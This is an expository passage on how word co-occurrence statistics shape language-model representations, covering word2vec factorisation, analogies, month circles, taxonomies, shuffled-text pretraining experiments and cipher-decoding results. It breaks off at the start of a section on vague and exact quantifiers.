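Levy and Goldberg's formula does not determine which compressed version of the table word2vec ends up with. The answer came from Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, for a slightly simplified version of word2vec. They replaced the objective with a polynomial that approximates it when the vectors are small, used the same vector for a word and for its role as a context, and chose the weights on pairs so that very common words did not dominate. With these changes, training amounts to making the products of the vectors match a table M as closely as possible, where

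M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

M is the difference between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance, divided by the average of the two. For "oculist" and "eyes", M is 0.67, close to their PMI of 0.69. For "lawyer" and "eyes", it is −1.2, compared with a PMI of −1.39. For two words that never occur together, M is −2, while PMI is minus infinity.

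Any symmetric table like M is a sum of simpler patterns, called eigenvectors. A pattern v assigns one number to each word, and its eigenvalue λ measures its strength. The pattern adds λ × v(i) × v(j) to the entry for words i and j, so it raises the entry when the two words have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. Karkada and colleagues proved that the trained vectors consist of the strongest patterns, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. A word i has the vector

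( √λ₁ × v₁(i), √λ₂ × v₂(i), …, √λ_d × v_d(i) )

where d is the length of the vectors. The square roots are there because the product of two vectors multiplies two of them together, which restores the full λ. (Rotating all the vectors together makes no difference, because rotation leaves the products unchanged.) If training starts from very small random vectors, it builds the patterns one at a time, strongest first, and each takes a time roughly in inverse proportion to its eigenvalue. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as using shorter vectors.

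In two billion words of Wikipedia, the strongest pattern corresponded to people's names, the second to government and the third to geography, which are three of the encyclopedia's main subjects. The hundredth had no recognisable theme. The researchers then compared several ways of producing 200-entry vectors for 10,000 words on a standard set of analogies.

| How the vectors were made | Analogies correct |
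|---|---|
| Word2vec training | 68.0% |
| Training with the simplified objective | 65.1% |
| Strongest patterns of M, by direct calculation | 66.3% |
| Strongest patterns of the positive PMI table, by direct calculation | 50.6% |
| Strongest patterns of the full PMI table, by direct calculation | 8.4% |

The direct calculation of M uses no neural network, takes about ten minutes on one graphics card, and scores almost as high as word2vec. This is strong evidence that the co-occurrence counts already contain the information word2vec uses to solve analogies. The PMI table does badly because word pairs that almost never occur together have huge negative values, and the calculation uses most of its limited capacity to fit them. Karkada and colleagues add that word2vec's objective is very flat near its optimum, so training stops far from the PMI values it would reach in theory. Levy and Goldberg's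 formula describes that optimum correctly but is a poor guide to the vectors people use.

### Why the true frequencies earn the lowest penalty

A language model's cross-entropy is the average of its logarithmic penalties on each next word. Suppose "The oculist examined my" occurs four times in a corpus, followed three times by "eyes" and once by "glasses". A model that gives "eyes" a probability of 3/4 and "glasses" 1/4 has a cross-entropy of 0.81 bits on these four words. A model that gives each word 1/2 has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and an overconfident model that gives "eyes" 0.9 and "glasses" 0.1 has one of 0.94 bits.

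The model's average penalty is lowest when its probabilities equal the true frequencies. If p is the frequency of each next word and q is the model's probability for it, the average penalty exceeds the penalty for using p itself by the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the words that occur. Because ln x is never larger than x − 1, the sum of p × ln(q/p) is at most the sum of p × (q/p − 1), which is the sum of the q's minus the sum of the p's. The p's add up to 1 and the q's to no more than 1, so this difference is zero or less. The excess is the negative of the sum of p × ln(q/p), so it is zero or more, and it is zero only when q equals p for every word. The lowest possible penalty is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable each next word is, given what came before.

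The last step of a language model resembles word2vec. The network turns the preceding text into a context vector h and has a word vector w for each possible next word. Each word's score is the product w · h, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. When the training loss is at its minimum, the difference between two words' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies in that context. For example, if "eyes" follows "The oculist examined my" three times as often as "glasses" does, its score has to be higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. The scores form a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, which the network has to factor into word vectors and context vectors.

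Most words never follow a given context. A word's probability is zero only if its score is infinitely far below the others, so training keeps pushing the scores of these absent words down and never finishes. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out how this affects the vectors. To make the problem solvable, they ignored the network's internals and let training choose any vector for each context. They also added a small penalty on the size of the vectors and studied what happens as the penalty shrinks to zero, as a stand-in for very long training. Under these conditions, the table of scores splits into two parts. One part stays finite and stores the frequencies, such as the 1.10 between "eyes" and "glasses". The other grows without limit and depends only on which words follow which contexts, not on how often.

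Since the growing part eventually dominates, two contexts that allow the same set of next words end up with vectors pointing in the same direction, even if those words occur with different frequencies in the two contexts. The finite part still encodes the frequencies, so the model can predict them correctly.

### An example with four words and six contexts

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, used this result to explain how categories such as "animal" could emerge in a model that is never given them in training. In a simple example, the vocabulary has four words and the corpus has six contexts. "Dog" and "cat" both follow "She fed her" and "He stroked the". "Tulip" and "oak" both follow "She watered the" and "He planted a". Only "dog" follows "The puppy grew into a", and only "cat" follows "The kitten grew into a".

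Word and context co-occurrences can be recorded in a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows the context and 0 if it does not. The average of each column is then subtracted from its entries. This does not affect the predicted probabilities, because they stay the same when the same number is added to every word's score for a context.

| | She fed her | He stroked the | She watered the | He planted a | The puppy grew into a | The kitten grew into a |
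|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| tulip | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| oak | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The rows and columns of this table stand for different things, so it has singular factors instead of eigenvectors. Each factor assigns a number to every word and every context, and its strength is called a singular value. The stronger factor, with a singular value of √4.5 (about 2.12), separates animals from plants by assigning ½ to "dog" and "cat" and −½ to "tulip" and "oak". The other factor, with a singular value of 1, assigns 0.71 to "dog", −0.71 to "cat" and zero to the plants. These two factors reproduce the table exactly.

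According to Zhao and Thrampoulidis, the word vectors and context vectors tend in direction toward these factors, each scaled by the square roots of the singular values. Multiplying the scaled factors together gives the following.

| | Animal or plant | Dog or cat |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.73 | −0.71 |
| tulip and oak | −0.73 | 0 |
| "She fed her" and "He stroked the" | 0.69 | 0 |
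| "She watered the" and "He planted a" | −0.69 | 0 |
| "The puppy grew into a" | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| "The kitten grew into a" | 0.34 | −0.71 |

The product of "dog" and "The puppy grew into a" is 0.73 × 0.34 + 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.75, which matches the table of centred values. The corpus contains no labels for animals and plants, but a network that fits it well has to place them on opposite sides. "Tulip" and "oak" have identical vectors because no context in this corpus distinguishes them. "Dog" and "cat" are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.03, because two of the four contexts they occur in serve only to distinguish them. If there were a hundred shared contexts for animals and a hundred for plants instead of two each, the cosine of "dog" and "cat" would be 0.75. So similarity here reflects the balance between the contexts two words share and those they do not, as Harris proposed.

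In this example the vectors approach exactly the direction given by the centred table, and the example passes Zhao and colleagues' numerical test for this. For other corpora the centred table is an approximation. Zhao and colleagues proved that it is exact when the contexts are perfectly symmetrical, and supported it with experiments in other cases.

Larger factors also appear earlier in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis proved this for a simplified penalty, the squared error. Under that penalty, the time a factor takes to appear is inversely proportional to its singular value, so the split between animals and plants would emerge in slightly less than half the time of the split between "dog" and "cat". They have no proof for cross-entropy, the penalty developers use, but they observed the same order when they trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models)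 on short sentences about organisms. The transformer separated animals from plants after 20 passes through the data and learned finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, between 40 and 200 passes.

Factors from larger corpora are harder to interpret. With 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from children's stories and from Wikipedia, single factors mostly did not correspond to anything recognisable. Grouping words by their combination of signs on the five to seven strongest factors worked better, producing groups of past-tense verbs, proper names and prepositions from the stories, and months, numbers and units from Wikipedia. Contexts also matched words with the same combination of signs. For example, contexts ending in "want to" or "have to" matched a group of infinitive verbs. Most of the groups were grammatical, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute to the small samples and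 short contexts.

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory directly by training a four-layer transformer on a simplified set of stories with 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts, until its penalty was within about 0.0001 of the minimum. The similarities among its vectors closely matched those they had calculated from the data without any training. The vectors had 128 entries, more than the number of words, so the experiment met the theory's main condition by design. For GPT-2, a full-sized language model from 2019, the table was too large to factor, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis took the factors from the model's own vectors. They again found meaningful groups, but this does not test whether those factors match the ones in the text.

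### Analogies, months and taxonomies

Other papers start from the table M and predict what shapes the vectors should form. The oldest puzzle here is why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this by treating a word as a set of attributes, such as royal or female, each of which affects the word's contexts independently of the others.

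Suppose being royal makes a word 8 times as likely to occur near "crown", being female makes it half as likely, and "man" occurs near "crown" as often as chance predicts. The ratios of observed to chance frequency are then 1 for "man", ½ for "woman", 8 for "king" and 4 for "queen". Computing king − man + woman with these ratios gives 8 − 1 + ½ = 7.5, not the 4 for "queen". The base-2 logarithms of the ratios, which are PMI values, are 0, −1, 3 and 2, and the same calculation gives 3 − 0 + (−1) = 2, which is the value for "queen". The same holds for every other context word, because taking logarithms turns independent multiplications into additions. The PMI vectors of the four words therefore form a parallelogram.

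The researchers compared this model with Wikipedia's co-occurrence counts, using 19,544 analogies in 13 families, such as countries and nationalities or singulars and plurals. As the model implies, vectors made from the logarithms did better than vectors made from the raw ratios. The model also explains the odd earlier finding that deleting from the table all the pairs that exemplify a relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", hardly reduces the accuracy of analogies based on that relation. With eight yes-or-no attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the table, but only 256 entries link words that differ only in a given attribute. Removing them barely alters the strong patterns because the other entries still record the effect of that attribute on every other word.

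The tests covered only word embeddings. Arai and Tsugawa noted that newer models whose vectors change with context do worse at this arithmetic. Words with several senses, such as "bank", also break the assumption that each word has one bundle of attributes.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives curves instead of parallelograms for meanings that vary continuously. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March occur together roughly as often as June and August. Each row of the co-occurrence table for months is therefore roughly the row above it shifted by one place. The strongest non-constant patterns in such a table are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year. Using these two as coordinates puts the twelve months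 on a circle, in order. Weaker patterns complete two or more cycles per year, which makes the circle ripple in further dimensions.

Years form an open curve for similar reasons. In Wikipedia embeddings, the curve has kinks around the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that they stand out from neighbouring years. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map.

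Karkada and colleagues also found the circle of months, the curve of years and the map-like patterns in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. They gave the model short prompts such as "In the year 1776" and recorded its internal vectors for the last token. Some features of these vectors came from how the model splits text into tokens. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar vectors. The strongest pattern for the states separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest, and the researchers set it aside. They had to leave "May" out of the circle for the word embeddings because "may" is also a verb, but Gemma could use the prompt to distinguish the two.

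The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months in the table to the level expected by chance, which they describe as removing all such sentences. They then calculated new vectors with 1,000 entries for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to thousands of other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. These words carry enough information about the calendar to place the months, and changing 144 of the table's 625 million entries hardly affects a pattern that so many words share. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

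This result depends on compression. Vectors long enough to reproduce the edited table perfectly would also reproduce the erased entries, and the months would have no particular relation to one another. Shorter vectors have room only for patterns that many words share, and these patterns fill in the missing entries. The effect somewhat resembles inference, since the vectors relate January to February although nothing in the edited table does so directly. However, Karkada and colleagues ran the removal test only on word embeddings and did not retrain Gemma on text without such sentences.

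Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extended the approach to taxonomies, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They took the hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations among them, and found that the average association between two words falls steeply as the number of steps between them in the tree increases. In a small tree, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Their fitted curve gives an association of about 0.57 for a word and its parent, which are one step apart, 0.17 for siblings such as "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart, and 0.01 for "bird" and "tree", which are four steps apart.

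If association depends only on distance in the tree, those distances determine the patterns. The strongest pattern for these seven words has an eigenvalue of about 3.5 and gives them all the same sign. The next, at 2.7, is positive for one kingdom and negative for the other. The two after that, both at 1.8, separate "bird" from "fish" and "flower" from "tree". Nava and Wyart proved that this order, from coarse splits to fine ones, holds for any evenly branching tree in which association is positive and decreases with distance.

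The researchers tested the theory on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word. In both word2vec embeddings and the output word vectors of Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model, the strongest patterns matched the theory's predictions much better than when the researchers shuffled the words. They excluded words with more than one sense within the candidate set and words that Gemma does not store as a single token, so the test covers the part of the vocabulary where the theory is most likely to hold.

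Earlier, Kiho Park and colleagues had found that in language models, the direction that distinguishes "bird" from "animal" in general is roughly at right angles to the direction for "animal". They explained this arrangement by its usefulness, since it lets a model change the kind of animal without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart showed that vectors calculated purely from their co-occurrence curve have roughly the same right angles. So the right angles are not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies, but they do not rule one out. Gemma might have acquired the arrangement from co-occurrence and then come to use it, and Nava and Wyart allow that it may be useful.

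These papers strengthen the case that language models are distributional by representation, which previously depended on judging clusters by eye. The researchers calculated from the text where words should lie, then found approximately that arrangement in a language model. But the match is a correlation in two models from one company, and the theory behind it is about word2vec.

### The assumptions behind the mathematics

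The proofs for language models assume that training can set the vector for each context freely. A real network has to compute the vector for "She fed her" from its words, using the same weights it uses for every other context. The assumption makes the problem tractable but leaves out a large part of what language models do. In the proofs, a context that never occurred in the corpus has no column in the table and therefore no vector, whereas a real model gives sensible probabilities for sentences nobody has written. Zhao and Thrampoulidis list the role of the transformer's architecture among the open problems.

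Long contexts cause a related difficulty. Most passages of fifty words occur only once in any corpus, so their columns would contain a single 1. To reach the lowest possible penalty, a model would then have to memorise the text word for word, and a good language model stops well short of this. The growing part of the scores dominates only as the penalty approaches its minimum, so it is unclear how much of it a large model develops. Reassuringly, sets of short contexts, where the same words recur, produced recognisable groups.

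The proofs also require vectors with at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words. Gemma 2 2B uses vectors of 2,304 entries for about 256,000 tokens, which is more than a hundred times too few to store the whole table. In word2vec, losing part of the table helped with both analogies and the erased months, and Karkada and colleagues could calculate exactly which patterns survive. The theory of next-word prediction has no comparable result, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave the case of short vectors to future work.

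The explanations of analogies, months and taxonomies use only pairwise statistics (how often two words occur near each other). "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contribute the same word pairs to these statistics. But a model that treats the two sentences alike will predict the next word less well whenever the difference affects what follows, such as whether the next sentence mentions a vet or a doctor. To predict as well as possible, a model would have to store that difference too, along with every other regularity that helps to predict the text.

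## Word co-occurrence versus the full distribution of text

People who say language models capture "the statistics of language" may mean any of four things, which can favour different next words after "I was short of money, so the oculist kindly waived her". Word frequencies record how often each word occurs regardless of context, and favour "the", the most common word in English. Pairwise co-occurrence records which words appear near each other, and favours "eyes" because of "oculist". Short sequences, or n-grams, record which words follow the last one, two or four words, and may favour "right", which often follows "waived her" in legal writing. The full distribution gives the probability of each next word given everything before it, in order, and favours "fee".

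The full distribution of text determines its co-occurrence statistics. Anyone who knew the probability of every possible text could add up the probabilities of those in which "oculist" appears near "eyes", and do the same for every other pair of words to recover the pairwise table. The reverse is impossible because many different distributions of text share the same pairwise table. A model that matches the full distribution therefore also captures co-occurrence, so finding co-occurrence patterns in a language model, such as the circle of months, does not show that co-occurrence is all it has learned.

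### A calculation that co-occurrence cannot replace

Suppose a web page contains "4,327 × 6,819 = 29,505,81" and a model that reads one digit at a time has to predict the last digit. Very few people have probably written this product down. The answer is 3, because 7 × 9 = 63 and the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors. To keep the statistics simple, imagine a corpus with many products of numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, in which all sixteen combinations are equally common. The table gives the last digit of the product for each combination.

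| | ends in 1 | ends in 3 | ends in 7 | ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends in 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| ends in 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| ends in 7 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| ends in 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Each digit appears once in every row and once in every column. The first factor ends in 7 in a quarter of the products, the product ends in 3 in a quarter of them, and both happen in one sixteenth, as expected if the two were independent. Their PMI is therefore zero, and so is the PMI of every other pair of last digits. A model that uses only pairwise statistics can do no better than give each of the four digits a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits. The digits just before the blank, "581", barely help either. A model that combines the last digits of both factors can give "3" a probability close to 1, for a loss near zero. The probability stays a little below 1 because the distribution of text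 includes people's mistakes.

Counting three things at a time would be enough here, since there are only sixteen combinations, but not for a digit in the middle of a long product. The tenth digit from the right in the product of two ten-digit numbers depends on all twenty digits of the factors. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ such pairs of numbers, far more than the trillions of words in a training corpus. A network that reliably predicted that digit for new products would have to calculate it rather than look it up.

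A particular network may not learn to multiply. If one token in a million were the last digit of a product like the one above, learning to multiply would lower the average penalty by two millionths of a bit. That gain is so small that the network may use its capacity for something more common.

The four-step argument uses "statistics" to mean both word co-occurrence and the full distribution of text. Developers optimise a base model to match the full distribution. The common complaints about distributional models, such as that they represent "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" identically, come from models that stored co-occurrence. The limits of co-occurrence do not carry over to the full distribution, as the table of last digits shows. To save the argument, a critic would have to show either that truth conditions and reference leave no trace in the full distribution, or that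 networks cannot learn that trace from their training text.

### How far co-occurrence goes

Several experiments from the early 2020s measured how much models gained from co-occurrence alone. They used masked language models, which fill in missing words. These models are tiny by current standards, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, then trained new copies on damaged versions of the same text. In one version, they shuffled the words within each sentence so that no word kept its place, which destroys the grammar but preserves which words share a sentence. In another, they kept some runs of four words together and shuffled the rest. In a third, they drew words at random according to their frequency, which removes co-occurrence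 as well.

They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary sentences, training them further with labelled examples for particular tasks. One task was to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Another was to decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. They also tested the models' grammar without fine-tuning, by checking whether the models gave a grammatical word a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

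| Text used for pretraining | Finds the answer | Recognises paraphrases | Prefers the grammatical word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 92.5% | 94.5% | 88.1% |
| Shuffled, some four-word runs kept | 91.7% | 94.3% | 70.7% |
| Shuffled word by word | 89.1% | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Words drawn by frequency | 66.9% | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Across the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling lowered scores by 3.3 points on average, while drawing words by frequency lowered them by 18. Sinha and colleagues concluded that "purely distributional information" largely explains the success of pretraining, where "distributional" means which words occur together. This conclusion is limited because the models could also learn word order by fine-tuning on ordinary sentences. When the researchers shuffled those sentences too, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks. The models had no such opportunity on the grammar test, and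 their scores dropped sharply. On a different test, where other nouns stood between the subject and the verb, the score fell from 91% to 59%. Co-occurrence was nearly enough for the benchmarks of the time, partly because they required little grammar.

In *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits*, Chiang and Yogatama (2023) tested the distributional hypothesis with an invented language in which every meaning had two synonyms. They generated sentences from two sets of rules about which meanings follow which. In one corpus, either synonym could appear under either set of rules, so synonyms had the same contexts. In the other, each synonym appeared under only one set, so synonyms had different contexts. They pretrained a model on each corpus, then fine-tuned both to recognise certain patterns of meanings.

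The model pretrained on text in which synonyms shared contexts needed fewer labelled examples, as the hypothesis implies. It could also generalize from sentences with one set of synonyms to sentences with the other, though this faded with more fine-tuning unless a tenth of the examples used the second set. But when the researchers changed the rules about which meanings follow which, both pretrained models did better than an untrained one, and shared contexts gave no advantage. Pretraining had taught the models something useful besides which words are synonyms.

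The researchers then looked for the same effect in BERT, using one task on the sentiment of film reviews and another on entailment. They replaced words and phrases with rough paraphrases. If BERT generalised by treating expressions with similar contexts as equivalent, its answers should have changed most when it represented the contexts of the original and the paraphrase as most different. The correlation between these differences and the changes in its answers was below 0.15 in both tasks. Chiang and Yogatama point out that they studied only synonymy, measured contexts by a single neighbouring word, and used small models. Their result counts against explaining pretraining by similarity of context, but not against explaining it by the full distribution of text, since the model without shared contexts also learned only from text.

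### Simple statistics come first

Networks learn simple statistics before complicated ones. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on Wikipedia text and tested it during training on artificial "clones" of that text. Each clone preserved dependencies among up to a set number of tokens (two, three or more) and scrambled more complex ones. For example, two digits and the last digit of their product form a three-token dependency. For about the first 20 passes through the data, the model did about equally well on all the clones. After about 60, it stopped improving on the simple clones but continued to improve on the complex ones.

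The researchers also explained why a simplified network learns pairwise dependencies before three-way ones. Pairwise dependencies rely on the weights of one layer, whereas three-way dependencies rely on weights from two layers multiplied together. Near the start of training all the weights are close to zero, so their products are much smaller and barely change. On artificial data with four-way dependencies, a three-layer network's loss levelled off first at the lowest value possible with pairs, then at the lowest possible with triples, before the network learned the full pattern.

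The same order appears in larger language models. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated nonsense text in which each token depended only on its frequency, or only on the token before it. They tested the Pythia models on this text. These models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and their developers saved copies throughout training. The models predicted the nonsense best after only 64 to 256 training steps, then got worse at it until about step 1,024, as their predictions came to depend on richer patterns. Larger models later improved again, apparently because they could infer from the passage itself how it had been generated. So a table of word pairs was a fair description of these models only briefly, early in training.

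Short sequences still account for much of what trained models do. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* compares the probabilities that models give to words in ordinary sentences with each word's frequency, its probability after the preceding few words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. Together these three measures explain up to 98% of the variation. But that figure describes ordinary words, and the last digits of products are so rare that a model could get all of them right or all of them wrong without changing it. As training went on, the larger models' predictions also moved further away from probabilities based on the shortest sequences.

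*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measures how much preceding text a model needs to predict a token nearly as well as it does with the whole context. Models learn tokens that need more text later, and the trend continues past 256 tokens. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) studies the order in which transformers learn pairwise patterns of different breadth. Its transformers learned the most global patterns first and local ones last, but in its invented grammar "global" means a broad word class and "local" a subclass within it. The model grouped tokens into broad classes by step 24,000, into halves of those classes by step 69,000 and into quarters by step 134,000. This is compatible with the first paper's result because a table of which token follows which would show all three levels.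 The order from coarse to fine also agrees with the mathematics of factorisation.

Why models learn in this order is less certain than the order itself. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) suggests that networks may learn simple patterns first only because those patterns are frequent. The order might also have lasting effects. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) gives the example of "Patrick is irritating to talk to", which is grammatical, and "Patrick is about to talk to", which is not. In a large corpus of American English, the word pair in the ungrammatical sentence is 649 times as frequent as the one in the grammatical sentence. The paper hypothesizes that a model can acquire the wrong preference during its word-pair stage and never fully lose it.

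### Traces of prediction in exact tasks

If next-word prediction shapes everything a model does, it should affect performance even on tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as decoding shift ciphers. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding only requires moving the letters back. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that models would nevertheless do worse when the decoded message was improbable text.

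Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. The best output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The factor P(output) is how probable the output is as a piece of text. In a cipher it should not matter, because only one message fits the code, and P(input | output) is zero for all the others. But a network's estimates are never perfect, so it may estimate P(input | output) as slightly above zero for wrong messages, and P(output) can then affect which message it produces.

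One test sentence was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq", which differs by one letter from "punatrq", the encoding of "changed". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model estimates P(input | output) as 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed", and that "changed" is fifty times as probable in this sentence. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 5, which gives "changed" a probability of 85%. GPT-4 did answer "changed". On sentences altered in this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more probable wrong sentence more often than the right one.

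In *Embers of Autoregression*, the longer version of the study, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and 13% when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

They also found that GPT-4 did better on common tasks than on rare ones of similar difficulty. In shift ciphers, for example, puzzle forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the usual textbook example. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right for these three shifts, and less than 3% for any other shift.

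| Common task | GPT-4 | Comparison task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Sort numbers upwards | 82% | Sort them downwards | 80% |

(Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.) The last two rows are the most persuasive. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4's accuracy differed greatly between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but hardly at all between ascending and descending order. The difficulty of sorting backwards doesn't easily explain this.

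A perfect predictor of the full distribution would not make these errors. It would decode the jumbled sentence as reliably as the ordinary one, because the preceding text determines the answer. The network falls short of the distribution by relying on which text is probable when it has learned a rule only weakly. But GPT-4 cannot have memorised "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", so decoding even 13% of such sentences required something like the rule. McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable cases are harder for language models, not impossible. They mostly asked for an answer directly, without letting the model work step by step.

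Sensitivity to probability weakened, but did not disappear, when OpenAI trained a model specifically to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, a model that writes out hidden steps before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still varied with the probability of the answer, from 47% to 92%. It did far better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks. For example, it scored 100% when joining the first letters of words and 99.9% on the rarer task of joining their second letters, though it used many more hidden tokens on the second letters. Differences in accuracy between common and rare versions reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i". The researchers suggest that probability could influence both how the model writes its hidden steps and how it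 chooses among possible lines of reasoning.

Models have improved so much since 2024 that none of these percentages describes current systems. The method is still useful, and *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) refines it. In its test, a model receives random strings of letters and has to name the alphabetic shift supposedly used to encode them. The strings encode nothing, so every shift from 0 to 25 fits equally well, and any stable preference among them must come from the model. The tests use small versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2.

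### The redescription fallacy

Some critics argue that because developers train language models to predict text, predicting text is all the models do, and so they cannot reason. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the "redescription fallacy" and find two mistakes in it. The first is to ignore post-training, which optimises models for other things. The second is to treat a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does, which is a mistake even for base models. In the multiplication example, "it predicts the next digit" and "it multiplies the last digits" could both be true descriptions of the same process.

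The cipher results fit this diagnosis. McCoy and colleagues compare language models to the human spine, which evolved in animals that walked on four legs and gives people back pain now that they walk on two. The spine's history explains the pain, but it doesn't mean that people cannot walk upright. Similarly, next-word prediction can explain which problems are hard for a model without limiting what it can do.

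Not every argument from training commits the fallacy. Millière and Buckner accept that a model's training data and objective plausibly constrain what it can learn, and that complexity theory proves limits on what transformers can compute under certain conditions. The argument that text contains no information about what words refer to is a claim about the data, and it needs a separate answer.

A more careful sceptic grants that models go beyond memorised text, but holds that they succeed only on problems similar to their training examples. Failures after trivial changes in wording support this view. Experiments that control the training data provide evidence against it. In one that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained models only on text where each verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the right verb form in new sentences where many words separated the two.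 Short-sequence statistics would not be enough for that. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the word next to the verb is "cabinet", which would favour "is".

Mathematical proofs from November 2026 are much stronger evidence against the view that systems built on text prediction cannot reason exactly. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certifies it as correct. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, both with Lean versions, that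 VP ≠ VNP ("I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", Scott Aaronson, November 2026). This means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a function of a matrix, grows faster than any polynomial in the matrix's size. The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP had both been open for decades, so no model could have copied a proof from its training text, and the checker would have rejected a step that was merely plausible. Systems built on text prediction can therefore reason exactly, but the proofs do not show that text prediction alone is enough. Developers also train such systems by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and a proof checker can reject faulty steps while a system works. Alpöge also describes guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude pulled ahead near the end ("Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis",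 Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

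## Vague and exact quantifiers as a test

Quantifiers are expressions for amounts, and they let researchers test numerically the third step of the four-step argument, that distributional models miss truth conditions. If language models are distributional models and that step is right, the language models' judgements should resemble people's more closely on vague quantifiers such as "many" than on exact ones such as "more than half". Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 and reported the opposite.

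### Two kinds of threshold

The truth condition for "more than half" becomes one for "many" if an open threshold, θ, takes the place of one half:

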